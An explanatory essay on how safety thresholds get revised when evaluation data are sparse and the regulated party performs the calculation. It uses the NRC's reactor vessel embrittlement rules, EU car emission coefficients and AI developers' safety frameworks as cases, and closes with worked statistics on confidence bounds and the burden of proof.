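# Revising deployment thresholds when evaluation data are sparse and the regulated party performs the recalculation

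## What a deployment threshold is and what it means to revise one

A deployment threshold is a stated level of some quantity beyond which a company may not operate or release a system without further measures or approval. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have used such thresholds for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to write their own. Whoever sets a threshold must rely on what is known at the time, and eventually someone wants to change it. The change is hardest to judge when there are few relevant measurements and the regulated party, the company that must obey the threshold, also performs the recalculation. The recalculation is a new computation of the quantity that is compared with the threshold.

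Neutrons from a nuclear reactor's core slowly make the thick steel vessel around it brittle, so that sudden cooling could crack the vessel. The federal rule *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*, in the eCFR, requires US operators to calculate a temperature that tracks this embrittlement and compare it with a limit of 270 or 300 °F, depending on the part of the vessel.

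A bank must fund part of its business with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Supervisors let some large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need, and a lower risk estimate lets the bank hold less capital.

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are company policies built largely on the "if-then commitments" that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. The developer commits to taking the precautions listed in its policy if tests show that a model has reached a predefined level of some dangerous ability, such as helping a user make a biological weapon.

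### The parts of a threshold

The number printed in a rule is only one part of it. The rule exists to prevent some harm. Since nobody can measure that harm in advance, the rule names a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, and a method for measuring the proxy. It also includes a margin for uncertainty, usually an allowance added to the estimate or subtracted from the limit. The remaining parts are the limit itself and the consequence of crossing it. For example, the European Union's Euro 6 standard for car exhaust includes a limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Each change in the right-hand column below is invented, and each would loosen the rule without changing that limit. The opposite change would tighten it.

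| Part | In the exhaust rule | A change that loosens the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Illness from polluted air | Protect city residents only, and exempt cars registered in the country |
| Proxy | Nitrogen oxides per kilometre | Leave one of the oxides out of the count |
| Method | A test drive | Run the test indoors on rollers, at gentle speeds |
| Margin | An allowance for measurement error | Enlarge the allowance in the carmaker's favour |
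| Limit | 80 mg/km | Apply it to the average of a maker's cars instead of each car |
| Consequence | No approval, so no sales | Charge a fine and approve the car anyway |

Something close to this happened in 2016, when the European Commission set limits for a new road test because laboratory tests had failed to reflect what cars emit in real driving and some cars carried rigged software. Citing statistical and technical uncertainty, the Commission also multiplied the 80 mg/km limit by correction coefficients, so that a car could emit 168 mg/km on the road for a transitional period and 120 mg/km after that. It had tightened the method and loosened the margin without changing the 80 mg/km limit itself. To use invented figures, a car that emits 75 mg/km in the laboratory and 400 mg/km on the road used to pass and now fails. Another that emits 75 mg/km in the laboratory and 150 mg/km on the road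 passes throughout the transitional period, at nearly twice the printed limit.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. The General Court of the European Union, in *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), held that the Commission had no power to alter the limit in this way, and that such a large difference made it impossible to know whether a car complied with Euro 6. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), dismissed the cities' actions because the regulation did not directly concern them, so it did not rule on the coefficients themselves. An adviser to that court had earlier sided with the cities on the substance in a non-binding opinion, quoted in *Capital Cities Lose Last Round in EU Court Fight for Cleaner Air* (Bloomberg, 2022). Whatever the law, the General Court was right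 that a margin can grow so large that the limit provides little information.

Margins also differ in direction. The US reactor rule adds its margin to the estimated temperature, so uncertainty counts against the operator, whereas the Commission's coefficients counted uncertainty in the carmaker's favour.

A stated limit can also change while the rule stays about as strict. US regulators of rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe this change in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and point out that the total barely changed, since three times 30 is 90. Still, a launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no other risk would fail the old test and pass the new one.

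To know whether a rule has changed, a reader has to check all of its parts. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers rewrite their safety frameworks, counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters any of six features: the threshold or trigger, the commitment's scope, who must act, how strongly the wording binds, what the developer discloses, and what follows from a result.

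### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The choice of proxy for AI is still disputed. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself. Aviation has long had a risk threshold. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues give an AI example, which would cap the increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

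The harm a model could lead to depends not only on its abilities but also on how many malicious actors there are, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. If the number of groups trying to build a weapon doubles while the model stays the same, its scores on capability tests won't change, but the risk from having it available will rise, perhaps doubling.

Even so, developers mostly use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that developers can measure abilities more easily than risks, and that AI lacks the accident records and well-understood failure modes on which aviation bases its figures. Koessler and colleagues accept this practical point and propose using both capability and risk thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable,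 then map how an ability could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the acceptable amount. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would let them inform these decisions but not determine them. They would use the computing power spent on training, an even cruder proxy, only as a first filter (the EU's AI Act uses a line of 10²⁵ operations).

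On this scheme, a capability threshold is a conclusion drawn from a map of pathways, and developments outside the laboratory can be a good reason to move it. Better defences against cyberattack might justify a higher threshold, and more attackers a lower one, even without new tests of any model.

### Three forms of sparse data

Data can be sparse in three ways, and taking more of the same measurements cures only one of them.

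Evaluation data are most obviously sparse when there are few measurements. If a failure occurs once in a billion flight-hours, a fleet that flies a million hours a year will have one about every thousand years on average. Few severe AI incidents have been recorded either, and Koessler and colleagues note that risk estimates therefore rely on modelling and expert judgment, which are less reliable.

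Measurements can also be plentiful but fall outside the range that matters. However many laboratory exhaust tests were run, they would not have shown what a car emits on a motorway. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced the same difficulty when it wrote a second, optional embrittlement test based on analyses that drew partly on three operating plants. In *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010), the Commission extended the results to the rest of the existing fleet because it had looked for features at those plants that could make the worst accidents more likely or more severe and found none. It declined to extend them to new reactor designs because it could not show beforehand that their vessels would behave the same way.

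Finally, all the measurements may be of a proxy for the risk. A developer can put ten thousand test questions to a model and learn its score to within a percentage point, yet remain as uncertain as before about how that score relates to an actual attack. This form of sparseness is the easiest to overlook, because the narrow error bar on the score can be mistaken for knowledge of the risk.

### Why the regulated party calculates

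The regulated party usually does the calculation because nobody else readily can. An operator has the vessel and its records, and an AI developer has the unreleased model, the computers to test it on and the people who know how it works. Regulators can order an evaluation but seldom have the specialist knowledge to design one, according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), and often they have not ordered one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries that host no leading AI developer, and found that outside the EU none of them places a binding duty on a model's developer to have it evaluated. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice for these models commit to specifying what risk is acceptable and determining whether their model meets that standard themselves,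 according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The party that does the calculation then also gains from a low answer. When data are abundant, this may do little damage, because a poor method soon produces predictions that fail. When data are sparse, defensible methods may give answers on both sides of the limit, and years may pass before any observation shows which was wrong. A company can bias the result without being dishonest if it keeps looking for errors until it gets an answer it likes. Koessler and colleagues list this among the main objections to risk thresholds, because the subjectivity of risk estimation gives a company room to reach the result it wants. The reactor rule creates a small instance of the same incentive. The operator runs the programme of steel samples, and if the results pass the rule's credibility tests, they halve one of the terms in the operator's margin.

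The case cited most often is the Boeing 737 MAX. US aviation authorities had gradually delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing itself, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that such delegation creates dangerous conflicts of interest, especially under commercial pressure, and Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems in 2020. A single case chosen because it ended in disaster can't be used to estimate how often self-calculation goes wrong, but it does show that the danger is real even in an industry with strong regulators and a great deal of data.

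Taking the calculation away from the company would not solve the problem either, at least for AI. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers and society's vulnerabilities. A developer that revises a capability threshold alone therefore lacks much of the information it needs.

Revision worsens the conflict of interest. One merit of a threshold is that it fixes the acceptable level before anyone knows the result, so a company cannot decide afterward that a bad result is acceptable. The company still has an incentive to produce a favorable result, and if it may also revise the threshold after seeing that result, it can influence both the result and the standard used to judge it.

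### Four ways to revise

A regulator or company that changes the limit changes it for everyone, in public, as with the rocket launches.

An alternative criterion leaves the original test in force and adds a second that a regulated party may choose to meet instead, usually on stated conditions. Because each party will pick whichever test it can pass, the option can only enlarge the set of systems that pass, even when the new test is more accurate. The conditions limit this effect. For instance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators who choose its newer test to analyse their inspection results for flaws in the steel.

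An exemption releases one party from a requirement because of that party's particular circumstances. For example, the builder of a new reactor design may ask for an exemption to use the newer test, provided it supplies an analysis of its own plant. Exemptions suit unusual cases, but if enough of them accumulate, they can loosen the requirement in general without anyone having argued for that change.

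The last way is to keep the limit and accept compensating measures. Reactor operators can reduce the number of neutrons that reach the vessel wall, or heat the steel to restore some of its toughness. Most AI capability thresholds are designed to work this way, so a model may exceed the threshold if the developer has adequate safeguards in place. The debate then shifts from how dangerous the model is to how well the safeguards work, which requires separate data to assess.

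### Reasons for revising, and which of them are evidence

New knowledge is evidence about safety. A flaw discovered in the old method is too, provided that whoever looked for flaws would also have reported one that made the limit too lax. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave both reasons in 2010. Its research had found that the risk of a crack through the vessel wall was much lower than earlier estimates, and it judged the older analysis needlessly conservative.

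The same notice also gives a different kind of reason. Several vessels were approaching the old limit, and others were likely to exceed it during the extra years that a renewed licence allows. But the fact that a limit is about to bind is not evidence about whether it is set correctly. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. That was information about Astra and gave no reason to think the threshold was too low. Revising at such moments is defensible, since a regulator with limited staff will sensibly study the limits that matter to somebody. But it skews which errors are found. Companies pay for research into limits that hold them back, and since a limit that is too lax holds nobody back, its error can go unnoticed for years.

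Competition is the most awkward of the four. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*), and according to the news report *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may now adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's release may reduce the risk that a second, similar model adds, even though it makes neither model safer. Koessler and colleagues think that for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, thresholds should usually limit this added risk. They also recognize that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Competition can therefore be evidence about the risk that one release adds, even while the total risk rises.

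Real revisions tend to mix these reasons. The European Commission defended its exhaust coefficients as an allowance for measurement uncertainty, which is a matter of evidence. BusinessGreen, in *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling*, reported that the coefficients followed industry lobbying and gave carmakers time to adapt. Both accounts may be true. A scheduled drop in the allowance from 168 to 120 looks more like time to adapt than a correction for instrument error, though better instruments would justify some of the drop. The Commission could have separated the two by publishing the measured error of the test equipment and setting the coefficient from that.

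## Deciding to revise and writing an alternative criterion: the US reactor vessel rule

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote its second embrittlement test in 2010, it published its reasons and its replies to the companies that objected to parts of the test. The record of how it decided to revise a threshold and drafted an alternative criterion is therefore unusually full, though following it requires a little metallurgy.

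### How a reactor vessel becomes brittle

Steel bends before it breaks when warm but can snap when cold. Engineers mark this change with a reference temperature, and the higher it is, the warmer the steel must be to resist a crack. To measure how far the reference temperature has shifted, they break notched samples with a swinging hammer at several temperatures and find the temperature at which a sample absorbs 30 foot-pounds of energy.

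Fast neutrons from the core raise the reference temperature. They knock atoms out of place and help copper in the steel gather into tiny clusters, and both make the metal harder to deform. The damage grows with the neutron dose and is worse in steel with more copper and nickel. It is also worse in steel that runs cooler, because heat lets some displaced atoms return to their places. Engineers worry most about the beltline, the band of vessel wall around the core.

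In normal operation the wall is at about 545 °F, hot enough that even badly embrittled steel stays tough. The danger is pressurized thermal shock. This can happen when a valve sticks open, the pressure falls and cold emergency water pours in. The inner face of the wall cools, but the hot metal behind it keeps it from shrinking freely, which stretches it. If the valve then closes, the pressure returns while the wall is still cold. The vessel cracks only if the stressed steel is brittle and already has a flaw, but a crack through the wall could drain the water that cools the core.

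### The 1985 rule

The NRC adopted its original rule in July 1985. The operator estimates the reference temperature that each weld, plate and forging in the beltline will have when the plant's licence expires. In its present form, which the eCFR prints, the estimate has three terms:

estimate = starting value + margin + shift

The starting value is the reference temperature of the new steel. The shift comes from a trend curve, a formula fitted to data from many reactors that predicts how much a given steel embrittles:

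shift = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f)

Here f is the neutron dose in units of 10¹⁹ fast neutrons per square centimetre, and CF is a chemistry factor that the operator reads from a table of copper and nickel contents. The margin allows for errors in the other two terms:

margin = 2 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the starting value and σ₂ that of the shift. If errors follow a bell curve, an allowance of two standard deviations leaves roughly one steel in forty more brittle than its estimate.

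Take an imaginary weld that runs up the side of a vessel, with 0.20% copper and 1.00% nickel. Nobody measured its starting value, so the operator uses a generic −56 °F, with a standard deviation of 17 °F. The standard deviation of the shift is 28 °F for welds, so the margin is 66 °F. The chemistry factor is 223 °F. At a dose of one unit the estimate is −56 + 66 + 223, or about 233 °F, which is under the limit of 270 °F. At two units the shift grows to 265 °F and the estimate to 275 °F, and the weld fails. (For welds that run around the vessel the limit is 300 °F, since internal pressure pulls on them only about half as hard.)

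If the operator has credible surveillance data (measurements on steel samples kept inside the vessel) and they confirm the chemistry factor, the standard deviation of the shift falls to 14 °F and the margin to 44 °F. The estimate is then 253 °F, and the same weld passes. Under this rule, an operator that lacks good data must therefore use a larger margin. An operator that has credible data must use them even if they raise the estimate.

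The NRC calls the limit a screening criterion because exceeding it does not automatically close the plant. The operator must first cut the neutron dose as far as reasonably practicable. If that is not enough, the operator can submit a safety analysis of the plant, and the NRC may approve continued operation case by case.

### Why the NRC wrote a second rule

The NRC began to reconsider the limits in 1999, according to *License Amendment Request to Implement 10 CFR 50.61a* (Vitale, 2014), the later application by the Palisades plant in Michigan to use the new rule. Researchers rebuilt the risk estimate with realistic inputs and an explicit treatment of uncertainty. To learn how many flaws a vessel contains, they examined steel from cancelled plants such as Shoreham in New York and filled the gaps with physical models and expert judgment. They also fitted a new trend curve to the surveillance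 data accumulated since the 1980s. This work produced the lower risk estimate that the NRC gave as a reason for revising the limits.

The revision was not urgent, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected no operating vessel to exceed the old limits within its original 40-year licence. The Commission did not name the vessels that were getting close in its notice, but Palisades was one of them. The plant's 2005 application for a renewed licence projected that its weakest welds would reach the limit in 2014.

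The NRC put the new criteria in a separate rule because adding them to the old one might confuse operators about which requirements applied to them. Keeping the old rule in force also had a legal advantage, because the new one could then be optional. US law requires the NRC to analyse new demands on existing plants, known as backfits, before imposing them, and the NRC concluded that an optional rule was not a backfit. A mandatory replacement would also have required plants far below the old limits to analyse their flaws for little benefit.

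The drawback of an optional rule is that the old trend curve stays in use wherever it is too lenient. NRC staff later found that the curve underpredicts embrittlement in vessels exposed to high doses. In 2022 they recommended a revised curve for those vessels alone (Poehler, 2026, *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking*).

### The two calculations compared

| | 1985 rule | 2010 alternative |
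|---|---|---|
| Quantity | One reference temperature for each piece of steel | The highest reference temperature for each type of weld, plate or forging, plus one sum |
| Trend curve | Copper, nickel and dose | Also manganese, phosphorus, coolant temperature and dose rate |
| Margin | Added to the estimate | None added |
| Role of surveillance data | Replace the chemistry factor and shrink the margin | Test whether the trend curve fits |
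| Flaw inspection | Not part of the test | Required |
| Risk target | None stated in the rule | Fewer than one through-wall crack per million reactor-years |

The new limits depend on the thickness of the wall. They fall as it gets thicker, because a thick wall develops larger temperature differences and therefore more stress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets them as follows, in °F:

| Part of the vessel | Up to 9.5 in. | 9.5 to 10.5 in. | 10.5 to 11.5 in. | 1985 limit |
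|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld running up the vessel | 269 | 230 | 222 | 270 |
| Plate | 356 | 305 | 293 | 270 |
| Sum of those two | 538 | 476 | 445 | None |
| Weld running around the vessel | 312 | 277 | 269 | 300 |
| Forging without cracks under its lining | 356 | 305 | 293 | 270 |
| Forging with cracks under its lining | 246 | 241 | 239 | 270 |

The old and new limits in this table can't be compared directly because they apply to different temperature estimates. The old estimate includes a margin, so it is deliberately high. The new one is a best estimate, and the NRC instead accounted for uncertainty when it calculated the risk from which it derived the new limits. The table therefore doesn't show that the NRC barely changed the limit for welds in thin vessels, tightened it for thick ones and loosened it for plates, though the numbers alone might suggest this.

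For the imaginary weld, at two units of dose and with average values for the other elements and the temperature, the new trend curve gives a shift of about 230 °F. Adding that to −56 °F gives 174 °F. Although the old limit of 270 °F and the new thin-vessel limit of 269 °F look almost the same, the weld failed the old one by 5 °F and passes the new one by 95 °F. The new estimate is 101 °F lower than the old one, 66 °F because it omits the margin and 35 °F because of the new curve. To find out how much looser the new test is, one would have to use a single risk model to calculate how often a vessel at each limit would crack.

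Moving the margin out of the estimate prevents operators from shrinking it, and it let the NRC weigh the uncertainty about embrittlement together with the uncertainty about accidents and flaws. But outsiders can no longer see from the rule how large the margin is, and anyone who thinks it is too small has to challenge the whole risk model.

The limit on the sum in the table covers a case the old test missed, because that test judged each piece of steel separately. A thin vessel with a weld at 269 °F and a plate at 356 °F would meet both separate limits, but the sum of the two temperatures is 625 °F, well above the permitted 538 °F. For welds that run around the vessel, the NRC set the limit far below what the target alone would allow, so a weld at that limit would contribute only one crack per hundred million reactor-years.

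Operating experience will never confirm that reactors meet the target, because sixty reactors exactly at the target would produce only about one through-wall crack every 17,000 years. Engineers can test only parts of the model, such as the trend curve and the assumed flaws, and the NRC's conditions for using the new rule concern two of those parts.

### What an operator must do to use it

An operator must apply for a change to its licence at least three years before its vessel is due to exceed the old limit. That gives the NRC time to refuse while the plant still has other options. The application must include the projected temperatures and all the assumptions behind them, and the operator may not use the new rule until the NRC's director of reactor regulation approves.

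The operator also inspects the beltline with ultrasound and counts the flaws, chiefly in the innermost inch of steel. Flaws there account for 97 to 99 percent of the calculated crack risk in a vessel at the limit. For every 1,000 inches of weld, the rule permits about 167 flaws deeper than 0.075 inches. Only one of those may be deeper than 0.425 inches, and none may be deeper than 0.475 inches. A separate table covers plates and forgings. If a vessel has too many flaws, the operator must show by further analysis that it still meets the target of one crack per million reactor-years. The looser limits depend on an assumption about flaws, and the inspection checks whether that assumption holds for the particular vessel.

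Qualified inspectors have up to a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw that matters, and they tend to overestimate the size of the flaws they find. At the industry's request, the NRC allowed operators to correct for these errors if they based the correction on test data and got the method approved. The NRC insisted on approval because the correction would take "extensive engineering judgment".

Finally, the operator compares its surveillance data with the trend curve in three statistical tests. These check whether the samples are on average more brittle than the curve predicts, whether the gap widens as the dose rises, and whether any individual samples are far above the curve. If the data pass all three, the operator must use the curve, even if its own steel has turned out better than predicted. If they fail any test, the operator must review the data and propose its own estimate to the NRC.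 The old rule allowed a reduction for good results, but this one doesn't, so an operator gains nothing by making its samples look better than the tests require.

The tests apply only if there are at least three measurements of the steel, taken at three different doses. With fewer, the operator must use the trend curve unchecked. The test for a widening gap needs at least three because a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so two measurements are not enough to distinguish a trend from chance. But the NRC could have compared the average with the curve using two measurements, or even one, if it had allowed a wider margin for chance.

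The provision also reverses the old rule's treatment of missing data. The old rule added an extra 21 °F of margin to the imaginary weld when its operator had no credible samples, but the alternative adds none. The steels about which least is known therefore face the fewest checks, although two other provisions partly compensate. Samples of the same steel from other plants can count towards the three, and an operator must report any information that significantly affects its estimate.

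### The dispute over the surveillance tests

The NRC received 54 comments on its first draft, in October 2007, and five on a revised draft the following August. All came from the industry, including the operator Duke and a trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI).

The commenters wanted the NRC to drop the surveillance check. They argued that the trend curve already allowed for variation between samples and that nobody had a sound method for adjusting its predictions to fit one vessel's results. In their view, if a sample disagreed with the curve, the likely cause was a mistake about the sample's composition or the conditions it had been kept in, so the curve remained the better guide.

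This argument has some force, because a curve fitted to samples from the whole industry averages out errors that could dominate three measurements from one vessel. An adjustment based on those three could easily make the prediction worse. But the argument depends on this vessel's steel behaving like the rest, which is what the check is meant to test. And if operators may attribute every bad result to a faulty sample, no measurement can count against the curve.

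The NRC kept the check. It accepted that no single method of adjustment existed but thought operators could justify one case by case. It also made the check more demanding. The final rule has three tests because the NRC had decided that one could not show whether a steel was embrittling faster than predicted at high doses.

The industry then asked the NRC to remove the slope test, which checks for a widening gap. Companies were planning to collect more samples at high doses, and they argued that a database covering the whole fleet would settle the question better than one vessel's results could. The NRC welcomed the plan but kept the test because there were so few high-dose data. It promised to reconsider both the curve and the checks once the new data arrived. That seems the right order, because the safeguard is needed until the data exist. An operator whose steel follows the curve would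 lose little by running the test in the meantime.

Only the industry commented, so the NRC heard several arguments that its checks were unnecessary and none that they were too weak. For example, nobody asked it to defend the exemption for steels with fewer than three measurements.

### From three plants to the whole fleet

The NRC's detailed accident models covered only three plants, too few to generalize statistically to every existing pressurized-water reactor, the type that can suffer this kind of shock. If one plant in five had some feature that made overcooling much worse, three plants picked at random would all lack it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

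The case for the step is that, according to the NRC, the worst accidents depend on physical features that these reactors share, such as the way water escapes from a broken pipe or a stuck valve. The NRC also looked for exceptions in the design, operation, training and procedures of a larger group of plants with badly embrittled vessels, and found none. This is much better evidence than three results alone, but it is only as good as the search, and training and procedures can change afterwards.

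The conditions for using the rule don't cover this weakness. An operator must check its vessel's flaws and steel, but it need not show that overcooling accidents at its plant resemble those in the model. The NRC could have required each applicant to make this comparison briefly.

The NRC was more careful about one kind of crack. The risk model left out cracks that run from the inner surface through the vessel's stainless steel lining and into the wall, because nobody had seen one in the beltline of a pressurized-water reactor. But in 1990 inspectors had found cracks of this sort, up to about a quarter of an inch into the steel, in the vessel head of Quad Cities Unit 2, a reactor of another type. The NRC therefore kept the assumption in the model but required operators to look for these cracks at every ultrasonic inspection, so that someone would notice if the assumption was wrong.

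### Palisades

Entergy owned Palisades when the plant applied. By then, recalculation had moved back the date at which the vessel would reach the old limit. An analysis in 2000 had originally put that date at 2014. In December 2010 Entergy submitted a new estimate of the neutron dose, based on how the plant had run, which moved the date to April 2017. A further update in June 2013 moved it to August 2017. The NRC reviewed and accepted both updates.

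The last four months affected the timetable. Vitale, the plant's site vice president, signed the application on 29 July 2014, just over three years before August 2017. If the April date had stood, the deadline for applying would have passed about three months before he signed. Entergy might then have applied sooner, and a good recalculation does replace assumptions with an operating record. Still, the deadline depended on the applicant's own estimate.

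Entergy enclosed an evaluation by Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer. Westinghouse found that every part of the vessel would stay below the new limits until the end of the renewed licence, that the surveillance data passed all the tests and that the flaws were within the permitted numbers. Vitale noted that the switch involved no physical change to the plant. It would change how the vessel was assessed but not how brittle it was.

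The NRC announced its approval on 23 November 2015 in an email to the press, which the campaign group Beyond Nuclear (2015) reproduced. The group complained that the NRC had not told the local residents and environmental groups who had contested the vessel's safety for over a decade. It also said that physical tests for Genkai Unit 1 in Japan had shown the predictions of embrittlement to be far too low. One Japanese reactor proves little about an American vessel made of different steel, but the case does show why the NRC was right to keep a check against real samples. By Entergy's account, Palisades had passed that check.

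Palisades closed in May 2022. Its next owner, Holtec, began winding down its operations and then decided to seek a restart. *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (Poole, 2025), the NRC's letter of 24 July 2025 approving the restart's emergency plan, includes a licence page that still authorizes the alternative rule. The NRC approved several other restart requests that day but was still reviewing a few, including one on steam generator repairs. Palisades thus kept its alternative criterion through closure and a change of owner. If the owner asks for a later licence expiry date, it will have to submit a new assessment of the vessel.

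### NuScale's petition

That same week the NRC refused another company's request for an alternative. NuScale, which designs small reactors, had petitioned in August 2019 to let operators replace the trend curve in the 1985 rule with a newer one from the standards body ASTM. NuScale's reactor was designed to run unusually cool, which worsens embrittlement, so the company's embrittlement estimate added one degree for every degree the vessel would run below 525 °F. The company considered this correction excessive and the old curve outdated.

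In *Alternative Method for Calculating Embrittlement for Steel Reactor Vessels* (2025), the NRC conceded that its staff had found the ASTM curve to be the best available alternative and more accurate than the old one. But NuScale had asked for the curve alone, without any procedure for checking its predictions against a plant's own samples. There were also few data at the temperature where NuScale's reactor would run. The NRC added that it had never insisted on the one-degree correction, and that NuScale had proposed another method during its design review but had declined to support it.

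The NRC put the burden of proof on the petitioner. One member of the public had objected that there could be no data on a reactor that hadn't been built. In its replies to comments, the NRC denied that it was responsible for finding evidence to support the change. A regulator with limited staff can hardly do research for everyone who asks, but this policy favours ideas the regulator already has. The NRC had itself spent about a decade building the case for the 2010 rule.

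Some of the NRC's other reasons are weaker. It faulted NuScale for failing to show an immediate safety issue, an odd demand to make of a company seeking relief from a rule it considers too strict. It also cited a study in which its own staff found that keeping the old curve carried relatively little risk, so replacing it would bring little benefit. The NRC was now using a finding of low risk to justify keeping a less accurate curve, though in 2010 it had used such a finding to justify writing a new rule. The two decisions can be reconciled, since operating plants stood to gain from the first, but they would do little to help a company predict the NRC's next decision.

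The NRC took almost six years to refuse the petition. The staff recommended denial in October 2021 in *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking on Alternative Method for Calculating Embrittlement* (Dorman, 2021), and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) recorded the Commission's agreement in June 2025. The subject remains open, and the NRC has scheduled a meeting on *RPV Embrittlement and Surveillance for Long-Term Operation* for November 2026, with updated or alternative trend curves on the agenda.

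The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which Power Magazine dates to 1 July 2026, is broader and may matter more. It would let operators submit their own risk-informed criteria as alternatives to prescriptive ones, and change some calculation methods without prior review if they adopt an acceptable programme for verifying their models. In 2010 the NRC wrote the alternative limits, the trend curve and the tests, and left the operator to supply the inputs. Under the proposal an operator could also draft the criterion, and the NRC would need enough expertise and time to find the weak assumptions in the operator's risk model.

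## Setting the burden of proof when measurements are few

The burden of proof determines which conclusion holds when the data are inconclusive. It is usually irrelevant when data are plentiful, but with only a handful of measurements it can decide the result by itself, and fairly simple statistics show how often it will.

### Bounds on a failure rate

Suppose a company tests a system 30 times and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be well above zero. A system that fails with probability p in each trial has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n trials cleanly. The upper confidence bound is the highest rate that the data leave plausible at a stated confidence level. For 95 percent confidence, it is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

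upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 30 trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5 percent. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 3 percent after 100 such trials and 1 percent after 300. This approximation is slightly too high for very small samples. At ten trials it gives 30 percent, while the exact formula gives 26 percent.

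The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to cases where some trials fail. If x of n trials fail, its upper end is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5 percent chance, and its lower end is the rate at which x or more would have the same chance. One failure in 30 trials gives an interval from 0.08 to 17 percent. If only high rates matter, one can put the whole 5 percent at the upper end, which lowers that end to 15 percent. Because failures come in whole numbers, the interval can't contain the true rate exactly 95 percent of the time, so it is made wide enough to contain it at least that often.

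Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1 percent. Thirty clean trials do not show whether a system is above or below it. If the company must prove that the rate is below 1 percent, it needs 299 clean trials, or 473 if one of them fails. Many good systems would not pass. A system with a true rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22 percent of the time. If the regulator must prove that the rate is above 1 percent, two failures in 30 trials are enough. But a system with a true rate of 5 percent has fewer than two failures in 30 trials 55 percent of the time, so a system at five times the limit would stay in use more often than not.

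These formulas assume that the trials are independent and share one failure probability. If a company writes 30 test cases and runs ten slight variations of each, it has 300 results. But if the variations of a case always succeed or fail together, it has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure probability after no failures is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. A miscalibrated instrument or a bad batch of material can also link trials. The trials have to resemble actual use, and the company has to count all of them, including any failures it attributes to a faulty setup. The calculated bound looks equally precise when these conditions are not met.

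### The mean-deviation test for reactor steel

Embrittlement is a temperature rather than a count, but the same choice arises. In the first of the three surveillance tests in the NRC's 2010 rule, the operator subtracts the shift that the trend curve predicts from each measured one and averages the differences. It keeps the curve unless the average exceeds an allowance:

allowance = 2.33σ/√n

Here n is the number of measurements and σ is the standard deviation of single measurements around the curve. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations only 1 percent of the time, so a steel that the curve predicts correctly has a 1 percent chance of failing the test.

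For welds with more than a trace of copper, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets σ at 26.4 °F. The allowance is then 35.5 °F with three measurements and 21.7 °F with eight. If the curve is 30 °F too low for some weld, the average of three measurements will scatter around 30 °F with a standard deviation of 26.4/√3, or 15.2 °F, and will fall within the allowance about 64 percent of the time. With eight measurements, the standard deviation is 9.3 °F and the weld passes about 19 percent of the time.

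The burden of proof could instead fall on the operator, who would have to show, at the same 1 percent level, that the curve is less than 30 °F too low. The average measurement could then be above the curve by at most 30 °F minus the allowance, which is 8.3 °F with eight measurements. With three, the average would have to be at least 5.5 °F below the curve, so the samples would have to turn out better than predicted. The table gives the chance that a weld passes under each rule, if measurement errors are independent and normally distributed.

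| Rule and true state of the weld | 3 measurements | 8 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the curve unless the data contradict it: curve correct | 99% | 99% |
| Keep the curve unless the data contradict it: curve 30 °F too low | 64% | 19% |
| Prove the error is below 30 °F: curve correct | 36% | 81% |
| Prove the error is below 30 °F: curve 30 °F too low | 1% | 1% |

No rule can eliminate both errors with only three measurements. An operator would need 17 to hold both error rates at 1 percent, but the rule's printed list of allowances stops at eight.

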